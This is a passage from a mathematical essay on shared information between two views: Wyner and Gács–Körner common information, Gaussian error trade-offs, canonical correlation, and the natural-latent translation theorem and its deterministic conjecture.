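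2. The errors can be divided among the positions. For two positions, use Q for the first, and use Q together with the first pair of views for the second. In each coordinate, the errors of these two variables add up to no more than the original error. Repeating the step and averaging over all n positions gives a triple for a single position, with redundancy errors of at most ε and a mediation error of at most I(X;Y) − R + 3ε.
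3. Let ε go to zero. The triples of a single position form a closed and bounded set, so some Q for one position has exactly zero redundancy errors and a mediation error of at most I(X;Y) − R.
4. If the support graph is connected, a Q with zero redundancy errors carries no information about the views. Its mediation error is therefore the whole of I(X;Y), and R must be zero.

Because of the second step, Alice and Bob gain nothing by waiting for more data. Any scheme for long sequences corresponds to a single-position variable that does at least as well on all three errors.

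Csirmaz also proves that the region reaches the origin only if X and Y are independent within each component. This part relies on an inequality due to Makarychev and colleagues, which holds for any five variables:

I(Q;Y|X) + I(Q;X|Y) + I(X;Y|Q) ≥ I(X;Y) − I(X;Y|U) − I(X;Y|V) − I(U;V)

Q does not appear on the right, so if one pair (U,V) makes the right side positive, every Q has a positive total error. Csirmaz constructs such a pair by letting U copy X and V copy Y, with occasional changes decided by a shared coin. When the coin calls for a change, each copy replaces one particular value with another. The noisy bit has only two values, so both copies are constant whenever this happens, for example U = 0 and V = 1.

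This proves that the origin cannot be reached, but it gives a poor estimate of the distance to it. For the noisy bit, the best setting of the coin guarantees only that the total error is at least about 0.0000025 bits, while the true minimum is about 0.039 bits.

*Beyond Mutual Information* (Matveev and Romashchenko, 2026) calls this minimum the entanglement of the pair. It is zero exactly when the Gács–Körner common information equals the mutual information. It is at most the smallest of H(X|Y), H(Y|X) and I(X;Y), because these are the total errors when Q is X, Y or a constant, respectively. The noisy bit's entanglement is 0.039, which is small in absolute terms but close to its upper bound of 0.045. The best Q has only about 15% less total error than Q = X.

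Matveev and Romashchenko also show how far from the origin the region can be. They choose a random edge of a graph and give one endpoint to each observer. If the graph is a balanced expander, in which any two large groups of points have about as many edges between them as expected by chance, the entanglement is as large as possible up to a logarithmic term. Such pairs can have a lot of mutual information, but no variable comes close to both being computable from each view and explaining all of that information.

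### Secure sampling and communication

Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran developed the region for a problem in cryptography called secure sampling. Alice and Bob want to draw a random pair (U,V), with U for her and V for him, so that neither learns more about the other's value than their own reveals. They start with a supply of correlated pairs (X,Y) and may exchange any number of messages. As they proceed, the region of everything they have seen can only grow towards the origin, because both of them know each message and Q can include it without increasing any of the errors. If they obtain r target pairs for each starting pair, the region of (X,Y) must therefore lie inside r times the region of (U,V), which limits r. Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran apply this limit to oblivious transfer, where Alice holds two strings and Bob receives one of his choice without her learning which. With one-bit strings,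 this has the same probabilities as the earlier example of the corner and side of a square. Suppose Alice and Bob start with two transfers of L-bit strings, one in each direction, and want two one-bit transfers. The axis points alone would allow r to be as large as (1+L)/2. But the starting region includes (1,1,0) for every L, because when Q contains both choices and both transferred strings, each person lacks only the other's one-bit choice. The target region has no point with zero mediation error and a total redundancy error below 2, so r is at most 1, however long the strings are.

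Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran (2014), in *Tension Bounds for Information Complexity*, use the region to find a lower limit on the number of bits that two people must exchange to compute a function of their separate inputs. If the inputs are independent, the region includes the origin before the exchange. The region may no longer include the origin once both people know the answer, and its distance from the origin is then a lower limit on the information they exchanged.

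A single shared bit can make this distance very large. Let X and Y be independent random strings of n bits, and let Z record whether the number of positions where both contain a 1 is odd. The mutual information between (X,Z) and (Y,Z) is at most 2 bits, but any variable that explains all of the dependence has a total redundancy error that grows in proportion to n. So even when two views have little mutual information, explaining their dependence can require an arbitrarily large amount of information about them.

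### What the region leaves open

The full boundary, like Wyner's measure, is hard to calculate because the search for the best Q is not convex. In 2014, Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran still described mapping the whole region as an outstanding challenge, and their results for oblivious transfer need only a few points of it. In 1974, Gray and Wyner conjectured a formula for the flipped bit's region in their network. Yu (2022) proved it in *Gray–Wyner and Mutual Information Regions for Doubly Symmetric Binary Sources*, which made the flipped bit the first nontrivial discrete pair with a known formula.

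The noisy bit is one of these pairs, so the affine map gives its region of tension exactly, and with it the minimum total error of 0.039. The Q that achieves this minimum equals the shared value where the views agree, except at about one in 2,400 such positions, and is a fair random bit where they differ. Its triple is about (0.018, 0.018, 0.002).

Knowing the whole region is not enough to single out a shared variable, because someone must still decide how much redundancy error to accept for a given reduction in mediation error, and the distribution does not determine that choice. The boundary may also include points that require choosing between two unrelated variables by a coin flip and recording the result, and a variable built that way would be an odd candidate for a concept.

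Several different variables can give the same point on the boundary. Suppose there are two independent squares, and Alice learns the corner of each while Bob learns the side. Q could be the corner of the first square and the side of the second, or the side of the first and the corner of the second. Both candidates have the triple (1,1,0), and no variable with zero mediation error has a smaller total. Yet knowing one candidate still leaves 2 bits of uncertainty about the other.

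## How small can the errors of a shared variable be at the same time?

For two thermometers in one room, the tradeoff between mediation error and redundancy error has a simple formula. As before, the readings X and Y are a Gaussian pair with variance 1 and a correlation ρ between 0 and 1. The true temperature explains all of their dependence, but we saw that even an accurate reading misses nearly half a bit about the temperature that the other reading provides. The first essay in a 2026 series on natural latents, *two classical answers to what do two variables share*, leaves open whether another Q could do better, perhaps by leaving a little of the dependence unexplained.

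### Relaxing Wyner's requirement

Wyner also considered incomplete explanations in his 1975 paper. Sula and Gastpar study them through relaxed Wyner common information:

C_γ(X;Y) = min I(X,Y;Q), where I(X;Y|Q) ≤ γ.

Here γ is the largest mediation error we accept. At γ = 0, C_γ is Wyner's original measure. Once γ reaches I(X;Y), a constant Q meets the limit, so C_γ is zero. In the Gray–Wyner network, C_γ is the size of the smallest shared message when the encoder may send γ bits per position more than the minimum total.

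For the Gaussian pair, let

r = √(1 − 2^(−2γ)),

which is the correlation at which a Gaussian pair has exactly γ bits of mutual information. Sula and Gastpar prove that, for γ up to I(X;Y),

C_γ(X;Y) = ½ log₂((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)) − ½ log₂((1 + r)/(1 − r)).

The first term is the Wyner common information of the pair itself, and the second is that of a pair with correlation r.

The Q that reaches this value differs in one respect from Wyner's hidden variable. The readings are again

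X = √s Q + √(1 − s) N₁ and Y = √s Q + √(1 − s) N₂,

but the noises N₁ and N₂ now have correlation r with each other, and s = (ρ − r)/(1 − r). Given Q, the readings therefore also have correlation r, which makes the mediation error exactly γ. As γ grows from 0 to I(X;Y), s falls from ρ to 0, and Q fades from the true temperature into noise unrelated to either reading.

To prove that no other Q does better, Sula and Gastpar drop the limit on mediation error and instead minimize the information in Q plus μ times the mediation error. This sum depends on Q only through the entropies of X, of Y and of the pair, all given Q, and a Gaussian Q minimizes it. That leaves a minimization over two-by-two covariance matrices, which ordinary calculus can solve. A mediation error of γ corresponds to μ = 1/r, so a small increase in the permitted error reduces the information needed in Q by 1/r times that increase.

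### The trade-off curve

By the identity in the previous section, the total redundancy error is the information in Q, minus I(X;Y), plus the mediation error. For a given mediation error, the Q with the least information therefore also has the least total redundancy error. Putting in Sula and Gastpar's formula gives a total of log₂((1 + ρ)/(1 + r)), which their Q divides equally between the views:

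redundancy error per view = ½ log₂((1 + ρ)/(1 + r)).

No Q with a mediation error of γ or less can have smaller redundancy errors for both views. The curve looks like this for two pairs of thermometers:

| Mediation error allowed (bits) | Redundancy error per view at ρ = 0.9 | Redundancy error per view at ρ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.463 | 0.496 |
| 0.01 | 0.383 | 0.416 |
| 0.1 | 0.241 | 0.275 |
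| 0.5 | 0.077 | 0.111 |
| 1 | 0.013 | 0.046 |

The first small allowance for unexplained information reduces the redundancy error most, because the curve is infinitely steep at γ = 0. At ρ = 0.9, the readings have 1.198 bits of mutual information, and leaving 0.1 bits of that (about 8%) unexplained nearly halves the redundancy error.

At the other end, Q starts as a constant. Making it depend faintly on the views removes 2ρ/(1 − ρ) bits of mediation error for each bit of redundancy error it adds to each view. This is 18 bits at ρ = 0.9 and 198 at ρ = 0.99, but only 1 at ρ = 1/3. The ratio rises smoothly with ρ, so the formula has no sharp threshold. A later essay in the series does infer one, claiming that strongly correlated views share rich concepts with little error and the rest have nothing worth sharing. One can still mark ρ ≈ 0.618 as the point below which complete explanations are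 hardly worthwhile, because each view's redundancy error at γ = 0 then exceeds the mutual information of the pair.

The two observers can have different redundancy errors. Yu also gives the Gaussian formula for this case, and it shows that lowering one error can raise the other by more. At ρ = 0.9 and γ = 0, reducing Alice's error from 0.463 to 0.1 bits raises Bob's to about 1.34 bits. Reducing hers to zero would require Q = X, and Bob would then be unable to determine infinitely many digits of Q. In the noisy bit, by contrast, setting Q = X gives Bob an error of only 0.045 bits.

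### Where the half bit comes from

At γ = 0, the redundancy error per view is ½ log₂(1 + ρ), which rises towards half a bit as the thermometers improve. When the thermometers are perfect (ρ = 1), however, the error drops to zero, because the readings are then identical and both observers know Q = X exactly.

A die of unknown bias shows why. Suppose Alice and Bob each roll it many times, recording only whether each roll is a six. Let Q be the probability of a six. Given Q, the two runs are independent, so the mediation error is zero. Bob's run doubles the size of Alice's sample, which halves the variance of her estimate. As with the thermometers, this gives her about half a bit of information about Q, whether she starts with a hundred rolls or a million. If every value of Q from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, Bob's run adds 0.42 bits when each has 10 rolls and 0.49 bits when each has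 100.

If they record all six faces, the bias consists of five free probabilities. Bob's run halves the variance in each of the five directions, and the redundancy error approaches 2.5 bits. The error is therefore half a bit for each continuous number in the explanation, so a concept made of many such numbers has a larger total error.

The die example shows how large the errors are for one natural explanation, but it does not prove that every other explanation has errors at least as large. Sula and Gastpar's formula proves this for Gaussian readings.

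The half bit that each observer lacks also becomes a smaller part of Q as the instruments improve. At ρ = 0.9, Wyner's Q carries 2.12 bits about the readings, and each observer lacks 22% of them. At ρ = 0.99, Q carries 3.82 bits and each observer lacks 13%, and at ρ = 0.9999 each lacks 7%. Alice knows the temperature ever more precisely, but she is never certain of the digit that is about the size of her measurement error, and Bob's reading always helps her with that digit.

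### Making the errors equal

Someone who wants all three errors to be small can look for the Q whose largest error is as small as possible. On the Gaussian curve, this is the point where mediation error and redundancy error are equal:

−½ log₂(1 − r²) = ½ log₂((1 + ρ)/(1 + r)).

The solution is r = ρ/(1 + ρ), and each error is then ½ log₂((1 + ρ)²/(1 + 2ρ)). At ρ = 0.9, r is about 0.474 and each error is about 0.183 bits. As ρ approaches 1, r approaches 1/2 and the errors approach ½ log₂(4/3), or about 0.208 bits.

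At this point s equals ρ², so Q has correlation ρ with each reading, the same correlation the readings have with each other. Q is then statistically the same as the reading of a third thermometer of equal quality. The three errors are equal because X, Y and Q are interchangeable, and each error is the information that two of them still share once the third is known.

This also explains why the errors do not vanish in the limit. Improving all three thermometers by the same factor shrinks the differences between their readings but keeps those differences in the same proportions. Given one reading, the errors of the other two relative to it have a correlation close to 1/2, however small they are.

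### Does every noisy world have such a floor?

For almost every distribution, the three errors of a shared variable cannot all be zero. Csirmaz proved that they can be zero together only if the views are independent within each component of the support graph. The essay that introduced Alice and Bob's cameras makes a broader claim based on the Gaussian curve, that every shared concept in a noisy world has an error floor determined by the amount of noise. But noise does not always cause errors in a shared variable. If the cameras in the room sometimes misread the window and the door but never the lamp, the lamp is still a shared variable with no errors.

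The height of the floor is a different matter, as Yu's formula for the flipped bit shows.

For the noisy bit, the errors are again equal when Q behaves like a third observer. The bits X, Y and Q all match with probability 0.9925, and each of them is the odd one out with probability 0.0025. Each error is about 0.015 bits, slightly less than the 0.020 bits per view of Wyner's hidden bit. The next table compares noisy bits and Gaussian pairs with the same correlation:

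| Correlation | Noisy bit, redundancy per view at γ = 0 | Noisy bit, each error when equal | Gaussian, redundancy per view at γ = 0 | Gaussian, each error when equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.114 | 0.070 | 0.463 | 0.183 |
| 0.99 | 0.020 | 0.015 | 0.496 | 0.205 |
| 0.999 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.500 | 0.207 |

As the noise shrinks, the floor falls towards zero for the bit and rises for the Gaussian pair. Therefore, the amount of noise does not determine the floor's height in general.

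The noisy bit has to behave this way because the region of tension changes continuously on fixed finite alphabets. The continuity bound of Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran does not cover the Gaussian pair, because it contains the logarithm of the alphabet size, which is infinite for real numbers. The bound also uses total variation distance, and a Gaussian pair with any correlation below 1 is at the maximum distance from a perfect copy because its two values are equal with probability zero.

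The die fits the same pattern, even though n rolls can produce only finitely many counts. The number of possible counts grows with n, and the two observers' counts usually differ, so longer runs never bring the pair close to a perfect copy on a fixed alphabet.

### Labels and quantities

Suppose instead that the die comes from a box with two equally likely kinds, one that shows a six with probability 1/4 and another that does so with probability 3/4. The kind of die is now a two-valued label that explains all of the dependence between the two runs, as the continuous bias did. After 20 rolls, Alice's uncertainty about the kind is about 0.032 bits, so Bob's run can add at most that much information about it. This uncertainty shrinks exponentially as the runs get longer.

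When the noise is small compared with the gap between labels, each observer almost always identifies the right label, so a second view adds little information. A continuous quantity has detail at every scale, including the scale of the noise, so a second view remains useful however small the noise is.

Observers can turn a quantity into a label by rounding it, but the label leaves the finer detail unexplained. Suppose the thermometer readings have a standard deviation of one degree and a correlation of 0.9999, and Alice and Bob both round to the nearest degree. Their rounded readings differ only about 1.1% of the time. If Q is Alice's rounded reading, Bob's rounded reading leaves at most about 0.1 bits of uncertainty about Q. But the original readings have 6.14 bits of mutual information, and Q leaves about 4 bits of that unexplained.

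The half-bit error therefore comes from explaining a continuous quantity completely. Two agents that track the exact weight of each sheep would have a redundancy error of up to half a bit for that weight, whereas if they only sorted animals into sheep and goats, they could in principle share those categories almost perfectly despite some noise.

### Views with many features

Real views have many features that overlap to different degrees. Harold Hotelling introduced a method for finding the overlap in 1936, called canonical correlation analysis. Karakasis and Saad recount that one of his examples compared the reading and arithmetic scores of schoolchildren. The method works in steps:

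1. Find the weighted sum of Alice's variables and the weighted sum of Bob's variables that have the highest correlation with each other. This correlation is ρ₁.
2. Look for the next best pair of sums, using only sums that are uncorrelated with those already found. Their correlation is ρ₂.
3. Continue until one view has no more independent sums to offer.

The numbers ρ₁ ≥ ρ₂ ≥ … are the canonical correlations. To compute them all at once, one rescales each view so that its covariance matrix is the identity, then takes the singular values of the matrix of covariances between the rescaled views.

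A component is strong here if its two versions agree well, regardless of its size in the data. Karakasis and Saad give the example of two neighbouring mobile-phone masts. Each receives high-power signals from nearby phones, which the other mast barely detects, and faint signals from phones near the boundary between them. A method that ranks signals by power discards the faint ones. Canonical correlation analysis can pick them out because both masts receive them.

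For Gaussian views, the components are independent of one another, so the mutual information is the sum of −½ log₂(1 − ρᵢ²) over all components, and the Wyner common information is the sum of ½ log₂((1 + ρᵢ)/(1 − ρᵢ)).

### The waterline

If we allow a total mediation error of γ, we have to decide how to spread it over the components. Sula and Gastpar prove that the best Q brings every strong component down to the same residual correlation r and ignores every component whose canonical correlation is already below r. Engineers call this kind of solution reverse water-filling, and the essays call r the waterline. Its level follows from the budget:

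Σ min(I(ρᵢ), I(r)) = γ, where I(ρ) = −½ log₂(1 − ρ²).

The rule follows from the 1/r trade-off in the scalar case. Slightly increasing the mediation error in one component reduces the information in Q by 1/r times that increase, where r is the component's residual correlation. The reduction is largest where the residual correlation is lowest, so we should raise the lowest residual correlations, and they rise together. A weak component's residual correlation stops rising when it reaches that component's canonical correlation, at which point Q contains no information about the component.

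Take three components with canonical correlations 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, which have 1.588 bits of mutual information in total:

| Mediation error allowed (bits) | Residual correlations | Components in Q | Redundancy error per view (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.21, 0.21, 0.21 | 3 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.51, 0.51, 0.30 | 2 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.76, 0.60, 0.30 | 1 | 0.06 |
| 1.588 | 0.90, 0.60, 0.30 | 0 | 0 |

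The weakest component drops out at γ ≈ 0.20, the middle one at 0.71 and the strongest at 1.588. By the identity, the same Q also has the smallest total redundancy error for each budget.

Under the tolerance δ, the best shared function of two independent noisy bits could keep either bit and drop the other. The waterline treats equally strong components alike, so it keeps both or drops both. It still does not determine how large γ should be.

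### Proof and prediction

Sula and Gastpar proved the scalar formula and the waterline rule in 2019. The trade-off curve follows from these results and the identity, which a few lines of algebra confirm. The 2026 essay series adds an interpretation of these results as limits on natural latents, and some predictions that need separate support.

Under the formula, the number of components in Q falls in steps as γ increases, but each component fades before it disappears. In the example, the middle component contributes 1 bit to Q at γ = 0, 0.69 bits at γ = 0.1 and 0.19 bits at γ = 0.5, and its contribution reaches zero smoothly at γ ≈ 0.71. The stronger component also becomes noisier over the same range. This only partly supports the prediction that, as conditions get worse, shared concepts lose their components one at a time in abrupt transitions, without blurring.

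The series also predicts that observers who are farther apart share fewer components. This requires the extra assumption that canonical correlations decay with distance, and it depends on how the error budget changes as they decay. The series suggests that the same pattern might appear inside neural networks, but only as a proposal for an experiment. It also announces a Gaussian result on deterministic latents, which the next section covers.

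Outside the Gaussian case, canonical correlations can miss shared structure entirely. *Common Information Components Analysis* (Gastpar and Sula, 2020) gives an example that we can build from the noisy bit. Alice sees a private fair coin flip and a second bit that records whether the coin differs from X. Bob sees a private coin of his own and a bit that records whether it differs from Y. None of Alice's bits is correlated with any of Bob's, so every canonical correlation is zero. But Alice can recover X by comparing her two bits, and Bob can likewise recover Y, so their views have 0.955 bits of mutual information.

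Gastpar and Sula's own method finds this structure. It first looks for the Q with the least information for a chosen γ, then gives each observer the most likely value of Q given their view. For Gaussian views, this reproduces canonical correlation analysis, and γ controls how many components it keeps. For the disguised noisy bit at γ = 0, it reduces Alice's view to X and Bob's to Y. The method assumes that the joint distribution is known.

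## When can one agent's concepts be translated into another's?

Unlike a thermometer, an agent has a model of what it observes, and two agents can make the same predictions with different latents. Wentworth and Lorell ask when one agent can be certain that its latent can be worked out from the other's, whatever latent the other uses. The two agents might be a person and an AI system, people from different cultures, or scientists working with an old theory and its replacement.

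### Two models of the same data

In this problem, X and Y are two parts of the world that Alice and Bob both predict. (In earlier sections, X was what Alice saw and Y was what Bob saw.) The agents agree on the probability of every pair (x,y). Alice explains the pairs with a latent Q_A and Bob with a latent Q_B, and each latent must account for all the dependence between X and Y.

Wentworth and Lorell call a variable M a mediator if it meets Wyner's requirement that X and Y be independent given M, or I(X;Y|M) = 0. They call a variable R a "redund" if it meets Gács and Körner's requirement that X and Y each determine it alone, so H(R|X) = H(R|Y) = 0. Their example of a redund is the colour of a bike in a photograph, which any small patch of the bike reveals.

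A natural latent is both a mediator and a redund. The standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. You can tell the temperature from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once you know it, the molecules in one chunk give no further information about those in a distant chunk.

### Any mediator determines any redund

The main theorem links the two kinds of variable. For any M and R,

H(R|M) ≤ H(R|X) + H(R|Y) + I(X;Y|M).

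If M is a mediator and R is a redund, the right side is zero, so R is a function of M. The proof takes three steps:

1. Split the uncertainty about R into what X would resolve and what it would not: H(R|M) = I(R;X|M) + H(R|M,X). The last term is at most H(R|X).
2. Put Y beside R. This cannot reduce the information about X, so I(R;X|M) ≤ I(R,Y;X|M).
3. Apply the chain rule: I(R,Y;X|M) = I(X;Y|M) + I(R;X|M,Y). The last term is at most H(R|Y).

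Wentworth and Lorell prove the theorem with diagrams instead. They attach one copy of R to X and another to Y. Since M separates X from Y, it also separates the two copies. A variable is independent of itself given M only if M determines it, so M must determine R. The first section used the same argument to show that any explanation of the two camera views must include the state of the lamp.

### The guarantee

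If Alice's latent Q_A is natural, it is a redund. Bob's latent Q_B is a mediator, so Q_A is a function of Q_B. Alice doesn't need to know anything about Q_B except that it is a mediator.

Conversely, if Alice's latent Q_A is a function of every latent that Bob might use, then Q_A is natural. Bob could use X or Y itself as his latent, since each is always a complete explanation. Q_A is therefore a function of X and also of Y, which makes it a redund. It is also a mediator by assumption, and a latent that is both is natural. The assumption is needed because a constant is a function of every latent but explains nothing.

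A natural latent is therefore the smallest mediator and the largest redund, and it is unique up to the names of its values. Wentworth and Lorell suggest, but do not prove, that these properties might lead different minds to the same concept. A system has a reason to keep the smallest mediator if it must make its predictions through a narrow channel, and to keep the largest redund if it must cope with the loss of any one input.

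The guarantee fails for the square described earlier, where Alice could use the corner (X) as her latent and Bob the side (Y). Both are mediators, but each leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the other, so neither is a redund. By the theorem, the uncertainty about Alice's latent given Bob's is at most 0 + 1 + 0 = 1 bit, and here it is exactly 1 bit.

The guarantee holds approximately for the noisy bit. If Alice's latent is X, its only error is H(X|Y), or 0.045 bits. Any complete explanation that Bob uses must therefore leave at most 0.045 bits of uncertainty about X. Wyner's hidden bit leaves about 0.025 bits.

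The inequality requires a joint distribution over R and M, but Alice's latent is defined in her model and Bob's in his. If Alice's latent is a function of X and Y, she can give Bob the function, and his model can then include her latent too. Otherwise, the inequality holds for every way of combining the two models that preserves each agent's probabilities.

Two agents who know that a translation exists must still find it. Wentworth and Lorell say that using words for natural latents could make communication easier, but the agents would have to work out which latent each word refers to and which parts of the world that latent is defined over. They must also divide the world into X and Y in the same way.

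### Two thousand coin flips

In an example from Wentworth and Lorell, Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which tells her whether heads or tails was more common. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips.

Let X and Y be the two batches, M the bias and R the median of the first batch. The batches are independent given the bias, so M is a perfect mediator. The first batch determines R exactly, and the second almost determines it because the two batches usually have the same median unless the bias is close to 1/2. An exact calculation gives H(R|Y) = 0.058 bits.

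As a check, 1,000 flips locate the bias to within roughly 0.03. The median is uncertain only if the bias falls within that distance of 1/2, which happens with probability about 0.06. In that range the uncertainty is at most 1 bit, so the average uncertainty should be around 0.06 bits.

Wentworth and Lorell's version of the theorem counts the larger redundancy error twice, so it guarantees only that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. They leave it as an exercise to show that 0.058 bits is enough, which follows from the inequality above because H(R|X) is zero. The actual value of H(R|M) is about 0.041 bits. Someone who knows the bias is uncertain only about one batch's chance variation, while someone who has seen only the second batch must also allow for that batch's variation, which makes their uncertainty √2 times as large.

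Neither variable in the example is close to a natural latent. The median is nearly a redund but a poor mediator, because it leaves unexplained about 2.9 of the roughly 3.9 bits of mutual information between the batches. The bias is a perfect mediator but fails as a redund, because no finite number of flips determines all of its digits.

### Why the theory has to be approximate

As shown earlier, a shared variable can have no errors only if the component label of the support graph explains all of the dependence between X and Y. This happens when Gács–Körner common information, mutual information and Wyner common information are equal. The label is then the only natural latent, up to renaming its values.

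The lamp in the room passes this test. Almost every probability table fails it, because the support graph has only one component, so the label is constant. A commenter on the early post *Natural Latents: The Math* describes probabilities of zero as "extremely load-bearing" in the exact case. *Introduction: Gaussian Natural Latents* (2026) gives the matching result for Gaussian systems, where a latent that meets the redundancy conditions exactly is independent of everything in the system. *two classical answers to what do two variables share* therefore treats natural latents as a theory of approximation.

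Wentworth and Lorell's own examples are approximate. Besides the gas, they consider a process with two timescales, in which part of the state almost never changes during a certain period and the rest is thoroughly mixed by the end. The part that persists is approximately natural between the start and the end. They also consider 1,000 rolls of a die of unknown bias. If each roll is a separate observable, the error bound grows with the number of rolls and becomes useless. Grouping the rolls into two halves of 500 works much better, because each half gives nearly the same estimate of the bias.

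But giving nearly the same estimate is not the same as having a small H(Q|X), and the two need different measures of error.

### Two kinds of redundancy error

The stochastic redundancy error is I(Q;Y|X), which is what Y would add about Q for someone who knows X. The deterministic error is H(Q|X), everything about Q that X leaves open. They are related by

H(Q|X) = I(Q;Y|X) + H(Q|X,Y).

The last term is the randomness that remains in Q given both observations. If Q is the state of the lamp together with an unrelated coin flip, its stochastic errors are zero, but each deterministic error is 1 bit.

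A reader of one of Wentworth and Lorell's posts gave a more realistic example. Temperature affects whether your mirror is foggy and whether you have goosebumps. Once you know the temperature, seeing one of these barely helps you predict the other, and once you have seen the mirror, checking for goosebumps adds little to what you know about the temperature. Temperature is therefore approximately a stochastic natural latent, although the two observations together don't come close to determining it. A deterministic latent would be something like "cold enough to fog the mirror", provided that goosebumps start at about the same temperature.

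The stochastic and deterministic versions give different guarantees. Wentworth and Lorell used the stochastic version in a March 2025 draft. *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* explains that, under this version, computing Alice's latent from Bob's requires added noise that is independent of everything else. For example, if Alice's latent includes a private coin flip, the flip can't be recovered from Bob's latent. The deterministic version guarantees that Alice's latent is a function of Bob's, with no added noise.

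*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* defines Q as "approximately determined" by X when the conditional entropy H(Q|X) is low, but leaves open whether some function of X then gives the right value of Q with high probability. Such a function exists, because the best guess of Q from X is wrong with probability at most H(Q|X)/2, with entropy in bits.

For a continuous quantity, a deterministic latent has to be some kind of rounding. In the previous section, rounding two thermometer readings to the nearest degree left most of their dependence unexplained. Finer rounding explains more but keeps digits that the second thermometer can't reproduce. If Q is the rounded first reading, the first reading determines Q exactly, and the other errors depend on the size of the step. For the same thermometers, with a standard deviation of one degree and a correlation of 0.9999, they are:

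| Rounding of the first reading | H(Q\|Y) (bits) | Mediation error (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None kept (Q is a constant) | 0 | 6.14 | 6.14 |
| To the nearest degree | 0.04 | 4.08 | 4.12 |
| To the nearest 0.05 degrees | 0.74 | 0.51 | 1.25 |
| To the nearest 0.01 degrees | 2.58 | 0.03 | 2.61 |

The best step is about 3.6 times the typical difference between the readings. Its total error is 1.25 bits, twice the 0.62 bits we can calculate for the best stochastic latent from Sula and Gastpar's formula.

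### A conjecture and a proof that failed

In April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof that there is always a deterministic latent nearly as good as the best stochastic one. They wanted the deterministic error to be at most a constant times the stochastic error, ideally with a constant of 2 or 3, and the bound to hold for errors of any size.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, announced their own proof that August, with a constant of 9. It had two main ideas:

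- **Resampling.** Replace Q with a fresh draw from p(q|x), so that the new latent depends on X alone. One redundancy error is then zero. Wentworth and Lorell believed that the other errors could grow only by a fixed factor.
- **Pareto optimality.** Improve the new latent until no error can fall without another rising. They argued that two values of the latent that can occur with the same observation must then make identical predictions. Merging such values costs nothing, and after all the merging, the observation determines the latent.

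The resampling step in the published proof was wrong. Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen (2026) recount in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* that they had planned to try for the bounty themselves and then decided to improve the constant in the proof. They found the flaw after about 20 hours of work. With Lorell's help, they strengthened their counterexamples until the error from that step had no limit.

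A pair of smoke detectors shows how this can happen. With a small probability d, only the first rings, and with probability d, both ring. Otherwise, both are silent. Let Q record whether the second detector rings. The only error is the uncertainty about Q that remains once we know whether the first detector rings. This averages 2d bits, because the first detector rings with probability 2d, and when it does, the second is equally likely to be ringing or silent, which is one bit of uncertainty.

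Suppose we resample Q from the first detector. When that detector is silent, the new Q is 0, and when it rings, the new Q is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The new Q depends only on the first detector, so that redundancy error disappears. But someone who knows only that the second detector is silent must allow for a small chance that the first one rang and the new Q is 1, so learning about the first detector would help them predict the new Q. This error is about (d/2)(log₂(1/d) + 0.44) bits. When d is one in a million, it is five times the original error, and the ratio grows without limit as d shrinks.

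This example doesn't refute the conjecture, since the original Q was already deterministic. Resampling was just a bad way to look for a deterministic latent. But the rest of the proof depended on resampling, because Pareto-optimal latents don't generally have the structure needed for merging.

### Searching for counterexamples

Harwood and Gillen then tried to prove or refute the conjecture. For many probability tables, they searched numerically for the stochastic latent and the deterministic latent with the smallest total errors, and compared the two totals.

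They examined the flipped bit most closely. The worst ratio they found was about 1.82, when X and Y differ with probability 0.11. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) and the mutual information I(X;Y) are both half a bit there, so a copy of X and a constant are equally good deterministic latents. The best stochastic latent has a total error of about 0.275 bits. For the noisy bit, where a copy is clearly better than a constant, the ratio is about 1.15. When X and Y differ more than a quarter of the time, the search found nothing better than a constant, so the ratio is 1.

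Searches over tables with three values per variable gave ratios up to about 1.79, apart from a few higher ones where the search had missed the best latent. Harwood and Gillen took this as moderately strong evidence for the conjecture, although larger tables have many local optima and are much harder to search.

A proof for all tables was harder to find. A constant, a copy of X and a copy of Y are always available as deterministic latents. *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* also shows that the redundancy errors of any function of X and Y are at most H(X|Y) and H(Y|X). The conjecture would follow if no stochastic latent could do much better than the best of those three latents.

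But a reader pointed out that this cannot work in general. Let X and Y be strings of 2k random bits that match in the first k positions and are independent in the rest. The shared half is an exact natural latent, while a constant, a copy of X and a copy of Y each have a total error of k bits. Any proof therefore needs a way to find the shared part of the data.

### The conjecture proved

In August 2026, *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic* (Lorell, 2026) presented a proof of the conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lorell had worked on it with AI models for about a month. The proof shows that, for any finite X and Y, some function of the data has a total deterministic error of at most 1,771 times the total stochastic error of any latent. A reader who had independently written the conjecture in Lean confirmed that the proof also covered that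 version.

Contributors have since reduced the constant to 698 and then to 96. Another Lean proof shows that it must be at least 1.948, slightly above the 1.838 that kept appearing in Lorell's tests. Lorell expects the true constant to be between 2 and 5. A further Lean proof extends the theorem to any number of observables, with a constant that depends on how many there are.

Combined with the translation theorem, this implies that if some latent has a total stochastic error of t bits, there is a function of the data that every complete explanation determines to within 96t bits. This bound is strong when t is tiny but weak for the thermometers, whose best stochastic total of 0.62 bits gives a bound of about 60 bits. By comparison, a constant has a total error of only 6.14 bits, and simple rounding has 1.25. The proof also doesn't show how to construct the function. Lorell described the proof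 as unfit to write out in prose and hopes for a simpler one that would show why the result is true.

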